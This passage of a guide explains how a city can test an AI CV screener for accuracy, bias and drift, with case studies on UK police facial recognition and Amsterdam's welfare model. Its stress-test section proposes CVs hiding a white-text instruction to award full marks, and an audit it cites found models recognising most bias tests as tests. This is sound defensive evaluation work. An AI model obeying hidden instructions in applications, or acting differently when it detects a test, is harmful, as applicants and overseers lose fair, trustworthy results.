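| Measured on other cases | Run past applications for the city's own posts | Outputs |
| Out of date | Resubmit a fixed set of applications and compare the scores with the previous run | Outputs, and logs that show the version |
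| Too vague to use | Apply the city's own definition of a correct result | Outputs |

One good set of labelled applications covers most of this table. But black-box testing can't tell the city:

- what the training data contained, and whether it included the test cases
- why the product undervalues a group (changing one detail in a CV can show that the detail matters, but not what in the model causes it)
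- that no rare input will set off a failure, because, as *Expanding External Access* notes, sampling can't efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs
- when the model company will next change its model, or how long it keeps applicants' data
- what the vendor tested before it sold the product

The city needs documents, contract terms or the vendor's help for these.

### Choosing past applications

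The city should draw a random sample from all applications for the relevant posts, for example all care posts in the past year. A sample of only the people it interviewed would leave out the overlooked applicants, who are the ones it fears are harmed. It should keep bad scans and half-empty forms in the sample, because the live product will receive them too. Its data protection officer needs to approve the reuse of the applications beforehand.

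The main criterion concerns an applicant's place in a ranking, so the city needs to submit every application for each vacancy it tests. Submitting applications takes little effort, but labelling them takes up recruiters' time, so the city can submit all the applications for 20 vacancies and label a random 60 from each. If a quarter of applicants are qualified, the 1,200 labelled applications will include about 300 qualified people. Labelling every application for four vacancies would give as many qualified people, but one unusual job description could distort a quarter of the results.

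If a fifth of those 300 people have foreign degrees, the city has only 60 cases for that group. It can label more randomly chosen applications from people with foreign degrees until it has enough. This is called oversampling, and the city has to correct for it when it calculates the overall rate. Suppose it ends up with 300 qualified people in each group, and the screener ranks 5% of those with domestic degrees and 11% of those with foreign degrees too low. Because people with foreign degrees are only a fifth of qualified applicants, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 11%, or 6.2%, rather than the simple average of 8%.

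### Getting reliable labels

Under the city's definition of a qualified applicant, two recruiters judge each application independently and a third settles any disagreement. At three minutes per application, 1,200 applications would take each of the two recruiters 60 hours. Judging the applications probably takes more staff time than any other part of the evaluation.

The recruiters' rate of agreement can look better than it is. If both call a quarter of applicants qualified, they would agree on 62.5% of cases by chance alone (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

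kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 88% observed agreement, kappa is 0.255 / 0.375, or 0.68. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If kappa is much lower than 0.68, the recruiters probably understand the requirements differently. The city should then clarify the requirements and have the recruiters label a new batch.

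Even a few wrong labels can change whether the product passes. Suppose the screener ranks 18 of 300 qualified applicants too low, a miss rate of 6%. If the recruiters also mislabel 25 of the 900 unqualified applicants as qualified, and the screener correctly ranks 20 of those low, the test will count 38 misses among 325 people. The measured rate is then 12%, and the product fails a limit it actually meets. The city should therefore reread every apparent miss and a random sample of the apparent successes. If it rereads only the misses, it will correct only the mistakes that make the product look bad.

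### How many cases are enough

A test on a sample gives an estimate, and the confidence interval shows how far off it could plausibly be. The Wilson interval works well for small rates. For an observed rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 18 of 300 qualified applicants are wrongly rejected, the rate is 6% and the interval runs from about 4% to 9%. The whole interval is below 10%, so the screener meets the city's limit. It would still pass with 19 wrong rejections and narrowly fail with 20.

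If the screener wrongly rejects 6 of the 60 people with foreign degrees, the rate is 10% and the interval runs from about 5% to 20%. The true rate could be half the 10% limit or twice it, so the result doesn't show whether the screener meets the limit. With 60 people, the group can pass only if the screener wrongly rejects at most one.

A small test will therefore fail many products that are good enough. If the true rate is 6%, a test on 60 people has only about a one in eight chance of showing that the rate is below 10%. A test on 300 people has nearly a two in three chance. The city needs about 390 qualified people for an 80% chance.

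Comparing two groups takes even more people. The city's warning level for selection rates is four-fifths of the highest group's rate, so if recruiters shortlist 30% of one group, the warning level for another is 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the city needs this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

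With rates of 30% and 24%, n is about 855 applicants per group. A city that hires several hundred people a year can find that many applicants in its large groups but not in its small ones.

A test can find no failures even when the system has some. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure still allow a rate of about 1%. For example, if the city checks 300 written reasons and finds none in which the screener marks someone down for their age, there could still be 50 such cases a year among 5,000 applications.

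### Changing one detail at a time

The city can reduce the number of cases it needs by submitting two versions of the same CV that differ in a single detail. Everything else about the applicant stays the same, so less of the variation comes from chance. Suppose it submits 400 CVs, once with a domestic degree and once with an equivalent foreign one. In 22 pairs, only the domestic version gets above the cut-off, and in 8 pairs only the foreign version does. McNemar's test uses only these 30 pairs, since the others show no preference. With b = 22 and c = 8:

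(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 13² / 30 = 5.6

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the screener probably favours domestic degrees. The gap is 14 pairs out of 400, or 3.5 percentage points. If domestic versions passed 30% of the time, detecting that gap by comparing two separate groups of real people would take about 2,600 people per group.

Two kinds of control make the result easier to trust. The city can submit some CVs twice, unchanged, to see how much scores vary between identical submissions. If 4% of identical pairs differ by more than five points, the city can't attribute most of a 5% result to the degree. The city can also remove a required certificate from one version of a CV, which should change the score. If it doesn't, the test or the product isn't working.

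The city should submit the two versions separately, mixed with ordinary applications. It also needs the labelled sample of real applicants, because people with foreign degrees may write their CVs in ways that a swapped degree doesn't reproduce.

### What hiring audits of language models have found

Researchers have used paired applications for decades to test employers, usually by changing the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan applied the method to 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They wrote fictitious profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements in the United States and made two versions of each profile, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview, for 24,024 pairs in all.

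The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. In 953 pairs only the version with the white name got a "yes", and in 443 only the version with the Black name did. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

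Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, got a different result by asking five models for a different output, a salary estimate. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average.

But the versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and a man a "technical" one. To separate the effect of gender from that of the adjectives, Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 CVs with the same descriptions for both genders. When the models were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns alone still raised the estimate in three of four models. When they were told to act as a senior expert, this happened in only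 one. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the most useful audit for someone designing a test. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applications. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent comparisons at the 5% level is about 40%. In Gao and colleagues' study, two of the models' racial gaps were no longer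 significant after a similar correction.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their test could detect by planting gaps of known size in the triage rankings. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest gaps from zero. The study is therefore good evidence against large differences in these models, but weaker evidence against small ones. The researchers also used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision and turned off the models' reasoning where they could.

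Their other results show how a test can mislead. When a model saw the same profile under four names side by side, it always ranked all four equally, and it did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked the purpose of the request, the models described 89% of these comparisons as a fairness or bias test, without being prompted towards that answer. A vendor that tests identical CVs side by side could therefore report perfect equality and learn nothing about normal use. When the profiles differed in quality, models favoured whichever applicant came first in the list. This effect was about as large as, or larger than, any difference between groups.

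Averages can also hide a problem. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by four models, with the candidates' names varied. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied with the name, mostly in the extreme cases. This could make decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, and an audit that compares only averages might miss it. The city should therefore read the pairs with the largest differences as well as calculating the average.

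This makes it hard to choose a product by its bias score. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reports that ten audit tools detected bias in ten leading models but ranked the models differently. A published audit can suggest what to look for, but the results depend so much on the model, the task and the wording that the city has to test the product it intends to use.

### Stress tests and repeated runs

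A random sample of past applications contains few difficult ones, so the city should make some. It can take 50 ordinary CVs and submit each again as a crooked scan, in a two-column layout, with the dates missing, or with an instruction to award full marks hidden in white text. It then compares each score with the score for the clean version. These results don't belong in the overall error rate, because the city chose the cases for their difficulty.

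The city should also submit the same 100 applications five times, on different days, and count how many applicants fall above the cut-off in some runs and below it in others. Setting the model's randomness control to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that two of the services they used added randomness they couldn't control, although Gao and colleagues treated their models' answers as deterministic at that setting.

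Repeated runs don't increase the number of people in the sample. For example, five runs of 300 applications give 1,500 scores but still cover only 300 applicants, so a confidence interval calculated from 1,500 cases would be much too narrow. The police tests below show how large this effect can be.

### The tests of police facial recognition in the UK

British police use face-search software bought from Cognitec to look for unknown suspects in the Police National Database. Officers submit a picture, for example from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar photographs of people taken in custody. Police run about 25,000 searches a month on around 19 million pictures, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office and the police, and the results came out in December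 2025.

The NPL describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some from the police cadets. It added their reference photographs to about 180,000 real custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran two kinds of search:

- In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's photograph was in the database. The NPL measured how often the software found it.
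- In 3,914 searches, it wasn't. The NPL measured how often the software returned somebody else with a similarity score above a threshold.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database. The table shows the effect of different thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, white people | False match, Black women |
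|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so results by ethnicity alone would have hidden much of the problem for Black women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

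Repeated searches on the same people make error rates less certain than the number of searches suggests. If all 3,914 of the NPL's searches had been independent, the overall false-match rate of 2.7% would have had a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. The NPL reports 0.5, because the searches came from only 401 people and a person who resembles someone else in one picture tends to do so in the next. There were only 60 Black women, so their rate of 9.9% has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%, but even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for white people. Unlike Vohra and Ravikiran, the NPL did not correct for the number of comparisons because a correction makes it easier to miss a real difference, which is a sensible choice when the purpose is to find problems.

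The mix of people in the searches also affected the results. With the same software and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates when the NPL gave each group equal weight, but 9% when it reweighted the searches to match police arrest numbers. The share of white men rose from 4% to 29%.

The test has limits that a police force would need to consider. The lighting in most of the volunteers' pictures was uncontrolled, but each picture had to be in focus and show the whole face, whereas security camera pictures are often blurred or show only part of a face. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, so it contains more people whom the software could confuse with a suspect. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the NPL tested version 5.5, which the police used, although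 version 5.9 was current. Cognitec said that later versions, which the police weren't using, were much less biased.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the Home Office and the police refused to tell reporters which match threshold the police use. However, the Home Office says that at this threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false matches appear.

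According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. They reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%. That figure doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. The police, as deployers, could have found out by following up a sample of them, which a laboratory can't do.

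The NPL has also tested an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. The Home Office says police can use the new algorithm at settings with no significant differences between groups.

### Testing the people who use the results

The NPL tested only the software. To catch its mistakes, the Home Office relied on a trained operator and an investigating officer, who are both supposed to check each possible match and look for other evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of a November 2026 police inspectorate report on how this works in practice. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not evidence, and some didn't always make enough further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the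 results. The inspectors also found people submitting blurred pictures or pictures with several faces.

The city would make the same mistake if it tested the screener and simply assumed that recruiters would correct it. It can test them with a simple experiment:

1. Choose 40 applications from qualified people whom the screener scored too low, and mix them with 160 that it scored correctly.
2. Give half the recruiters the applications with the scores and the other half the same applications without them.
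3. Compare how many of the 40 each half recognises as qualified.
4. Count how often recruiters with scores overrule a correct one, since overruling everything would also catch every mistake.

If recruiters recognise 80% of the 40 people when they work without scores but only 55% when they see them, the scores are making the recruiters worse at this part of their job. Testing the software alone would not show this. People who know they are in an experiment tend to be more careful than usual, so the real effect could be larger. The city can check this later by looking at how far down the list recruiters read in ordinary weeks.

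The last test before real use is a silent run, in which the screener scores every new application for perhaps three months while recruiters work as before, without seeing the scores. Dutta and colleagues also hid the sepsis scores from clinicians. A silent run uses current applicants and the live product, so it can reveal faults that tests on old files wouldn't, such as attachments that never reach the model. The city is still processing real people's data, so it needs to complete its data protection assessment first.

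The applicants whom only the recruiters chose or only the screener ranked highly deserve the most attention. A recruiter should judge them without knowing which group each came from. The recruiter should also read a random sample of the applications that both rejected, because otherwise the city won't find the qualified people whom both missed.

### When the labels or test cases are wrong

Past hiring decisions are useful for describing what the city did, but they can't show whether it decided correctly. Using them as the correct answers would save the 120 hours of labelling but could make the test misleading. If recruiters used to overlook foreign diplomas, a screener that also overlooks them will appear accurate, and a fairer one will appear to make mistakes.

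Job performance can't replace these labels either. If the city hired 8 of 300 applicants, it has no outcomes for the other 292, and more testing of the software can't supply them. The 8 it hired are also not typical of the rest. The city could interview one extra applicant per vacancy, chosen at random from those below the cut-off. Twenty vacancies would give 20 extra interviews, too few to reliably estimate the share of excellent candidates below the cut-off, but finding several would still be informative.

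Public test cases can also overstate performance if they were in the model's training data. Keita and colleagues used a public collection of CVs, and Vohra and Ravikiran used public profiles. This is reasonable for research that others should be able to repeat, but the city has its own applications and no reason to rely on public material. It shouldn't publish its test set, and it should check whether the vendor or the model company may train on what the city submits.

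### Language models as graders and writers of test cases

Checking 1,000 written reasons for false statements would take a recruiter days, so the city may want a second language model to do it. An imperfect grader changes the error rate it measures:

measured rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × share of correct reasons wrongly flagged

Suppose 4% of the reasons contain a false statement. If the grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the correct reasons, it will flag 8% of all reasons (3.2% + 4.8%), and most of those flags will be wrong. The city can estimate both of the grader's rates by having recruiters check random samples of flagged and unflagged reasons, and then calculate the true share of reasons with false statements. The city needs to repeat this whenever the grader's model changes.

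Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest two problems with using models as judges. Models favoured the first applicant in a list, so a grader that compares two texts should see them in both orders. The form of the question mattered even more. When the researchers disguised the comparisons between groups and used a multiple-choice question to ask what each request was for, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of them. But they also chose it for 74% of requests that contained no such comparison. When the models had to answer in their own words, they mentioned fairness only 2% of the time. A grader that is asked "Is this reason biased?" may likewise find bias because the question suggested it. To check for this, the city should include reasons it knows to be sound and count how many the grader flags as biased.

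If the grader and the screener use the same model or closely related ones, they may misread a Romanian diploma in the same way, and the grader would then mark the screener's mistake as correct. Using a different model for the grader reduces this risk, but two models trained on much of the same text can still share errors.

Language models are more useful for writing test cases, because they can produce hundreds of CVs for groups with few real applicants. These CVs are probably too easy, though, since the models that Castleman and colleagues tested did worse on real ones. Generated text may also go unchecked, as in Keita and colleagues' study, where a language model wrote the gendered descriptions and no human raters reviewed them. A test also can't measure the effect of a signal that the model doesn't pick up. When the researchers asked four models which group each full profile belonged to,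 the models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. For most of the rest, they answered that they couldn't tell.

The city can deal with much of this by having recruiters read the generated CVs before use, and by reporting results for those CVs separately from results for real applications. If the screener does well on the generated CVs and badly on the real ones, the city should base its judgment on the real ones.

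## Recording the evaluation, deciding on use and testing again

After the tests, the city has to decide whether to use the screener, based on a spreadsheet of scores and recruiters' judgements. It also needs a written record that would let someone who wasn't involved understand the decision and repeat the tests, because a year later the vendor may be running a different model and the official who organised the tests may have left.

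### The evaluation record

The table lists the fields of such a record, with an extract for care posts.

| Field | What to write | Extract |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Versions of the product and model, and all settings | Screener 4.2 on the model version of 3 November 2026 (according to the vendor), with the city's instructions no. 3 |
| Local purpose | The decision, the posts and how staff use the output | Ranking applicants for care posts; recruiters read the first 100 of about 300 applications |
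| Criteria and their date | Each limit, and when an official signed it | At most 10% of qualified applicants missed, overall and in each listed group, with the upper confidence limit below 10%; signed 12 January 2027 |
| Data source | Where the cases came from and how the city chose them | All applications for 20 care vacancies in 2026; recruiters labelled a random 60 from each |
| Method | How the city labelled and submitted the cases | Two recruiters judged each application without its score, and a third settled disagreements; live product, 8–12 February 2027 |
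| Results and uncertainty | Counts, rates and intervals | Missed overall: 18 of 300 (6%, interval 4–9%). Domestic degrees: 12 of 240 (5%, 3–9%). Foreign degrees: 6 of 60 (10%, 5–20%) |
| Deviations | Every departure from the plan, and the reason | Replaced one vacancy because its job description was missing |
| Unresolved gaps | Entries in the gap register | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Reviewer | Someone who took no part in the tests | Internal auditor, 1 March 2027 |
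| Decision | Outcome, conditions, person responsible and end date | Use within limits until 31 August 2027; head of recruitment |

The results include counts so that a reader can recalculate the intervals. The date of the criteria shows that the city set its limits before it saw the results. Most tests depart from their plan somewhere, and how much this matters depends on the reason. Replacing a vacancy because its job description was missing does little harm, but the result would be worthless if the city replaced one because the screener did badly on it.

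### The gap register

The gap register lists the facts that the city needed and could not find in the vendor's documents.

| Gap | Question to the vendor | Vendor's answer | City's test | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foreign degrees | How many did you test, and with what result? | Six CVs, no separate result | Missed 6 of 60 qualified applicants | Whether the true rate is below 10% |
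| 2. Romanian CVs | Which languages did you test? | English and German | None | How well the screener ranks them |
| 3. Model changes | How long will you use this version? | "Our supplier decides" | The same 200 applications every week | The date of the next change |
| 4. Age | Do you have results by age group? | Test report, in confidence | The city's results agree with the report | Nothing that affects the decision |

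The decision-maker should start with the last column. The city tested the screener on applicants with foreign degrees but still doesn't know whether it meets the limit for them, so this gap remains open.

The city should copy the vendor's answers word for word, with their dates, because the next step depends on which of the five kinds of gap it is dealing with. "We have no results" and "we can't share our results" require different next steps. The city should also keep closed entries, because a new model version can reopen them. For example, the vendor's age results apply only to the version it tested.

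### What existing templates add

Many deployers have no such records. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists five things commonly missing in about a dozen organisations: a list of the AI systems in use, a written reason for each system's classification, proof of human oversight, proof of monitoring and log storage, and a plan for incidents. Teams would point to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight, though it doesn't show who can overrule the system or when. Sharma runs a company in this field and gives no counts, so this is a practitioner's impression. The list can help check a deployer's procedures, but it doesn't include a test of how well the system works.

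ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society, and on when to repeat the assessment. It covers benefits and foreseeable misuse, which a test record may leave out, but a deployer still has to set its own limits. For reporting the tests themselves, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) mentions two formats, STREAM for tests of what the most advanced models can do and Audit Cards for the context and methods of an audit.

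Sharma also recommends 16 practical guides that Spain's AI supervisory agency published in December 2025, before the Act was amended. The city will have to complete the official rights-assessment template in any case, and can copy much of it from its own record.

### Three possible findings

A test can show that an error rate is acceptable, that it is unacceptable, or neither. Under the city's 10% limit, the finding depends on how many qualified applicants the city included in the test and how many of them the screener missed.

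| Finding | Meaning | Missed out of 60 | Missed out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown acceptable | The whole interval is below 10% | 0–1 | 0–19 |
| Not shown | The interval includes 10%, or there was no test | 2–10 | 20–40 |
| Shown unacceptable | The whole interval is above 10% | 11 or more | 41 or more |

The city should record "not shown" as a separate finding because it calls for a different response. People often miss this distinction. After a test too small to detect bias, a vendor may report "no evidence of bias", while a critic may treat the same result as proof of bias.

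### Deciding whether to use the system

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| The city has shown that every criterion is met | Use |
| A criterion is not shown or not met, but a restriction would prevent the harm | Use within limits |
| A criterion is not shown, no restriction would help, and the city can get the evidence | Obtain more evidence, and keep the scores out of real decisions meanwhile |
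| Anything else | Do not use |

The city's criteria require it to suspend use of the screener, regardless of the table, if there is a confirmed case of the screener marking someone down for a protected characteristic.

Under this rule, the city needs evidence that the screener is good enough, and failing to find a problem isn't sufficient. If the city instead rejected the screener only when it had shown an error rate to be unacceptable, it could easily miss a problem. For a group with a true error rate of 15%, a test on 60 people would miss the problem about seven times in ten. A test on ten people would miss it even more often, so the groups with the fewest applicants would get the least protection, and the vendor and the city would both have a reason to test as little as possible.

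The table lists restrictions before further tests because restrictions protect applicants immediately. But they work only if staff follow them. If recruiters must read all Romanian applications themselves, for example, someone has to check every month that they do.

If the city decides not to use the screener, it keeps its existing procedure, along with any errors that procedure produces. That is another reason to measure how many qualified applicants recruiters miss without the screener.

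### When the overall result passes and a group's result is inconclusive

In the extract, the screener passes overall and for domestic degrees, but the result for foreign degrees is "not shown". The city's limit applies to each group separately, and the overall result mostly reflects the 240 people with domestic degrees. That makes the overall result a poor reason to go ahead, although a manager might want to because it is good and 10% is not above the limit.

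A better argument for going ahead is that rejecting the screener could leave qualified applicants with foreign degrees worse off. Suppose recruiters working without the screener miss 25% of these applicants. Even the top of the screener's interval, 20%, is lower.

The city can take this argument seriously without relying on the screener alone. Recruiters could read the first 100 applications as planned, and then every remaining application from someone with a foreign degree, without seeing its score. A qualified applicant with a foreign degree would then miss out on an interview only if both the screener and the recruiter made a mistake. With miss rates of 20% and 25%, this would happen to 5% of such applicants if the mistakes were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because an unfamiliar diploma can mislead both.

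If a fifth of the 300 applicants have foreign degrees, the second reading would add at most 60 applications per vacancy, or up to three hours at three minutes each. The city should get legal advice first, because only one group would get a second reading. It could instead give one to anyone whose type of qualification the vendor hasn't tested, a more neutral rule that would cover many of the same people.

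Meanwhile, the city can label more applications from people with foreign degrees. It should decide in advance how many to label, for example enough to include 300 qualified people. If it recalculated after every batch and stopped at the first pass, a poor product would be more likely to pass by luck. The larger test may also be inconclusive. With 33 misses among 300 qualified people, the miss rate would be 11%, with an interval of about 8% to 15%. The city would then have to keep the second reading or stop using the screener for these posts.

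The rule should apply only to groups that the city listed before the test, because a city that divides its applicants into enough groups will always find an inconclusive result somewhere. Groups it thinks of later can go into the gap register and the next test. Some listed groups will always be too small to test properly, but a second reading for a small group takes little time.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

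Amsterdam faced a decision like this in 2023 over Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to flag those worth investigating. The city's own teams built it at an estimated cost of €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation with MIT Technology Review and others. Amsterdam would have been both provider and deployer under the Act's definitions. It had the code and the training data, so incomplete vendor documentation can't explain what went wrong.

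The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It did not use nationality, gender or age. The city's main measure of fairness was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results, based on totals that the city calculated for the reporters.

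| Stage | Fairness | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| First model, on past applications | Wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones | – |
| After the city reweighted the training data | Nearly equal shares for Western and non-Western nationalities | 20% more accurate in internal tests |
| Live pilot | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones | More investigations, and hardly any better than caseworkers at finding cases that warranted one |

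The accuracy figure comes from the Pulitzer Center's account. The results for the first model also depend on the measure. It wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants (40%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33%).

Lighthouse Reports suggests that one reason for the extra investigations was that more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare applicants. This mismatch resembles the prior probability shift that makes a screener's recommendations less reliable for a popular job. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but the mismatch doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

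Chance may explain part of the reversal, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would then be 12.2%, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six. The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and wanted about another year to test it. In the terms above, fairness was "not shown", but the model had failed to reduce investigations, one of its main purposes. The responsible city official stopped the project in November 2023.

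The city's documents agree with the investigation on the outline but differ on some details. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, dates the pilot from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' initial check, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register supports this, because it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them. A silent run would have let the city keep comparing the model's results with the caseworkers' initial checks.

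The register's entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still contains the claims made before the pilot, including that the model picks cases better than staff do. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not reproduce how it had originally split the data into training and test sets. A deployer can avoid both problems by storing the list of test cases with its evaluation record and adding later results to that record.

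After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The old procedure therefore needed correcting too, though that doesn't mean the city was wrong to stop using the AI system.

### How often hosted models change without notice

Smart Check's results changed even though the city controlled the model. The CV screener depends on a model that another company runs and can change at any time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on 189 endpoints (addresses at which companies offer models through an API) that researchers monitored for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first words of its answer. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that someone has changed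 the model or the way it runs.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. There were none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while the hosting company Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year. The companies did not confirm any changes. Two companies the researchers asked said they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't show whether a change made answers better or worse.

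Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A vendor that runs such a model on its own computers can keep the same version, but it loses that advantage if it rents the model from a hosting company. The city should therefore ask who runs the model as well as who made it.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites faults at Anthropic that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, with no change to the API. Anthropic confirmed the faults, which included a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests. The paper also cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% within three months in 2023. This is weaker evidence of silent changes because the study compared two openly different versions, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out.

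Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine model companies publish. All nine offered version identifiers, but only five documented how customers could stay on a fixed version, and none let an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten releases in nineteen months. If the vendor's software requests a model by a name like this, the model can change without the vendor doing anything. The contract should therefore require a fixed version wherever one exists.

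The vendor can check the model for changes by sending it the letter "x" every hour. This would cost about $0.14 a year, but it works only where the API reveals probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the answers. It searches for inputs where even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters the answers, and the researchers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints.

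### Logs and signs of drift

The city usually can't query the model directly, but it can monitor the product. For each application, it should log:

- the time, the vacancy and the versions of the product, model and instructions
- the application and job description as submitted, or a reference to stored copies
- the score, rank and written reason
- whether a recruiter opened the application, and what the recruiter decided

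The last item won't be in the product's automatic logs unless recruiters work inside the product. Article 26 requires the city to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. That minimum may be too short for recruitment, because a hiring round can take three months and a rejected applicant may complain long afterwards. Data protection law limits how long the city can keep personal data, so its data protection officer should help set the period. The evaluation record contains no names, so the city can keep it much longer.

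Drift is a gradual or unnoticed change in how the system behaves or in the cases it receives. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that ordinary software monitoring won't reveal it, because the product keeps running without error messages or delays. To find the cause, the city can resubmit a fixed set of applications every week and compare those results with its live ones.

| Fixed set | Live applications | Likely cause |
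|---|---|---|
| Scores change | Scores may change too | The vendor or model company changed something |
| Scores stay the same | Scores change | Different applicants or job descriptions |
| Scores stay the same | Recruiters overrule more scores | Recruiters' standards have changed, or they have noticed an old fault |

Some scores will change every week by chance. If 4% of identical applications normally differ by more than five points between runs, a rise to 12% needs an explanation, but another 4% doesn't. The fixed set should include many applications near the cut-off, where a small change in score affects whose application gets read.

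### Events that call for a new test

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The model provider updates the model, or the vendor switches to another | The fixed set, then the whole labelled sample |
| The vendor or the city changes the instructions or the cut-off | The labelled sample, before and after the change |
| The city wants to use the screener for new posts | A new labelled sample for those posts |
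| A new group of applicants or a new language appears | New cases from that group |
| Monitoring shows drift, or a recruiter confirms a serious complaint | The suspected cause, then whatever it affects |
| The decision reaches its end date | A full test on recent applications |

Retesting after a model update takes much less work than the first test because the city already has the labels. If it is still allowed to keep the applications, it can resubmit them and compare the new results with the old ones person by person.

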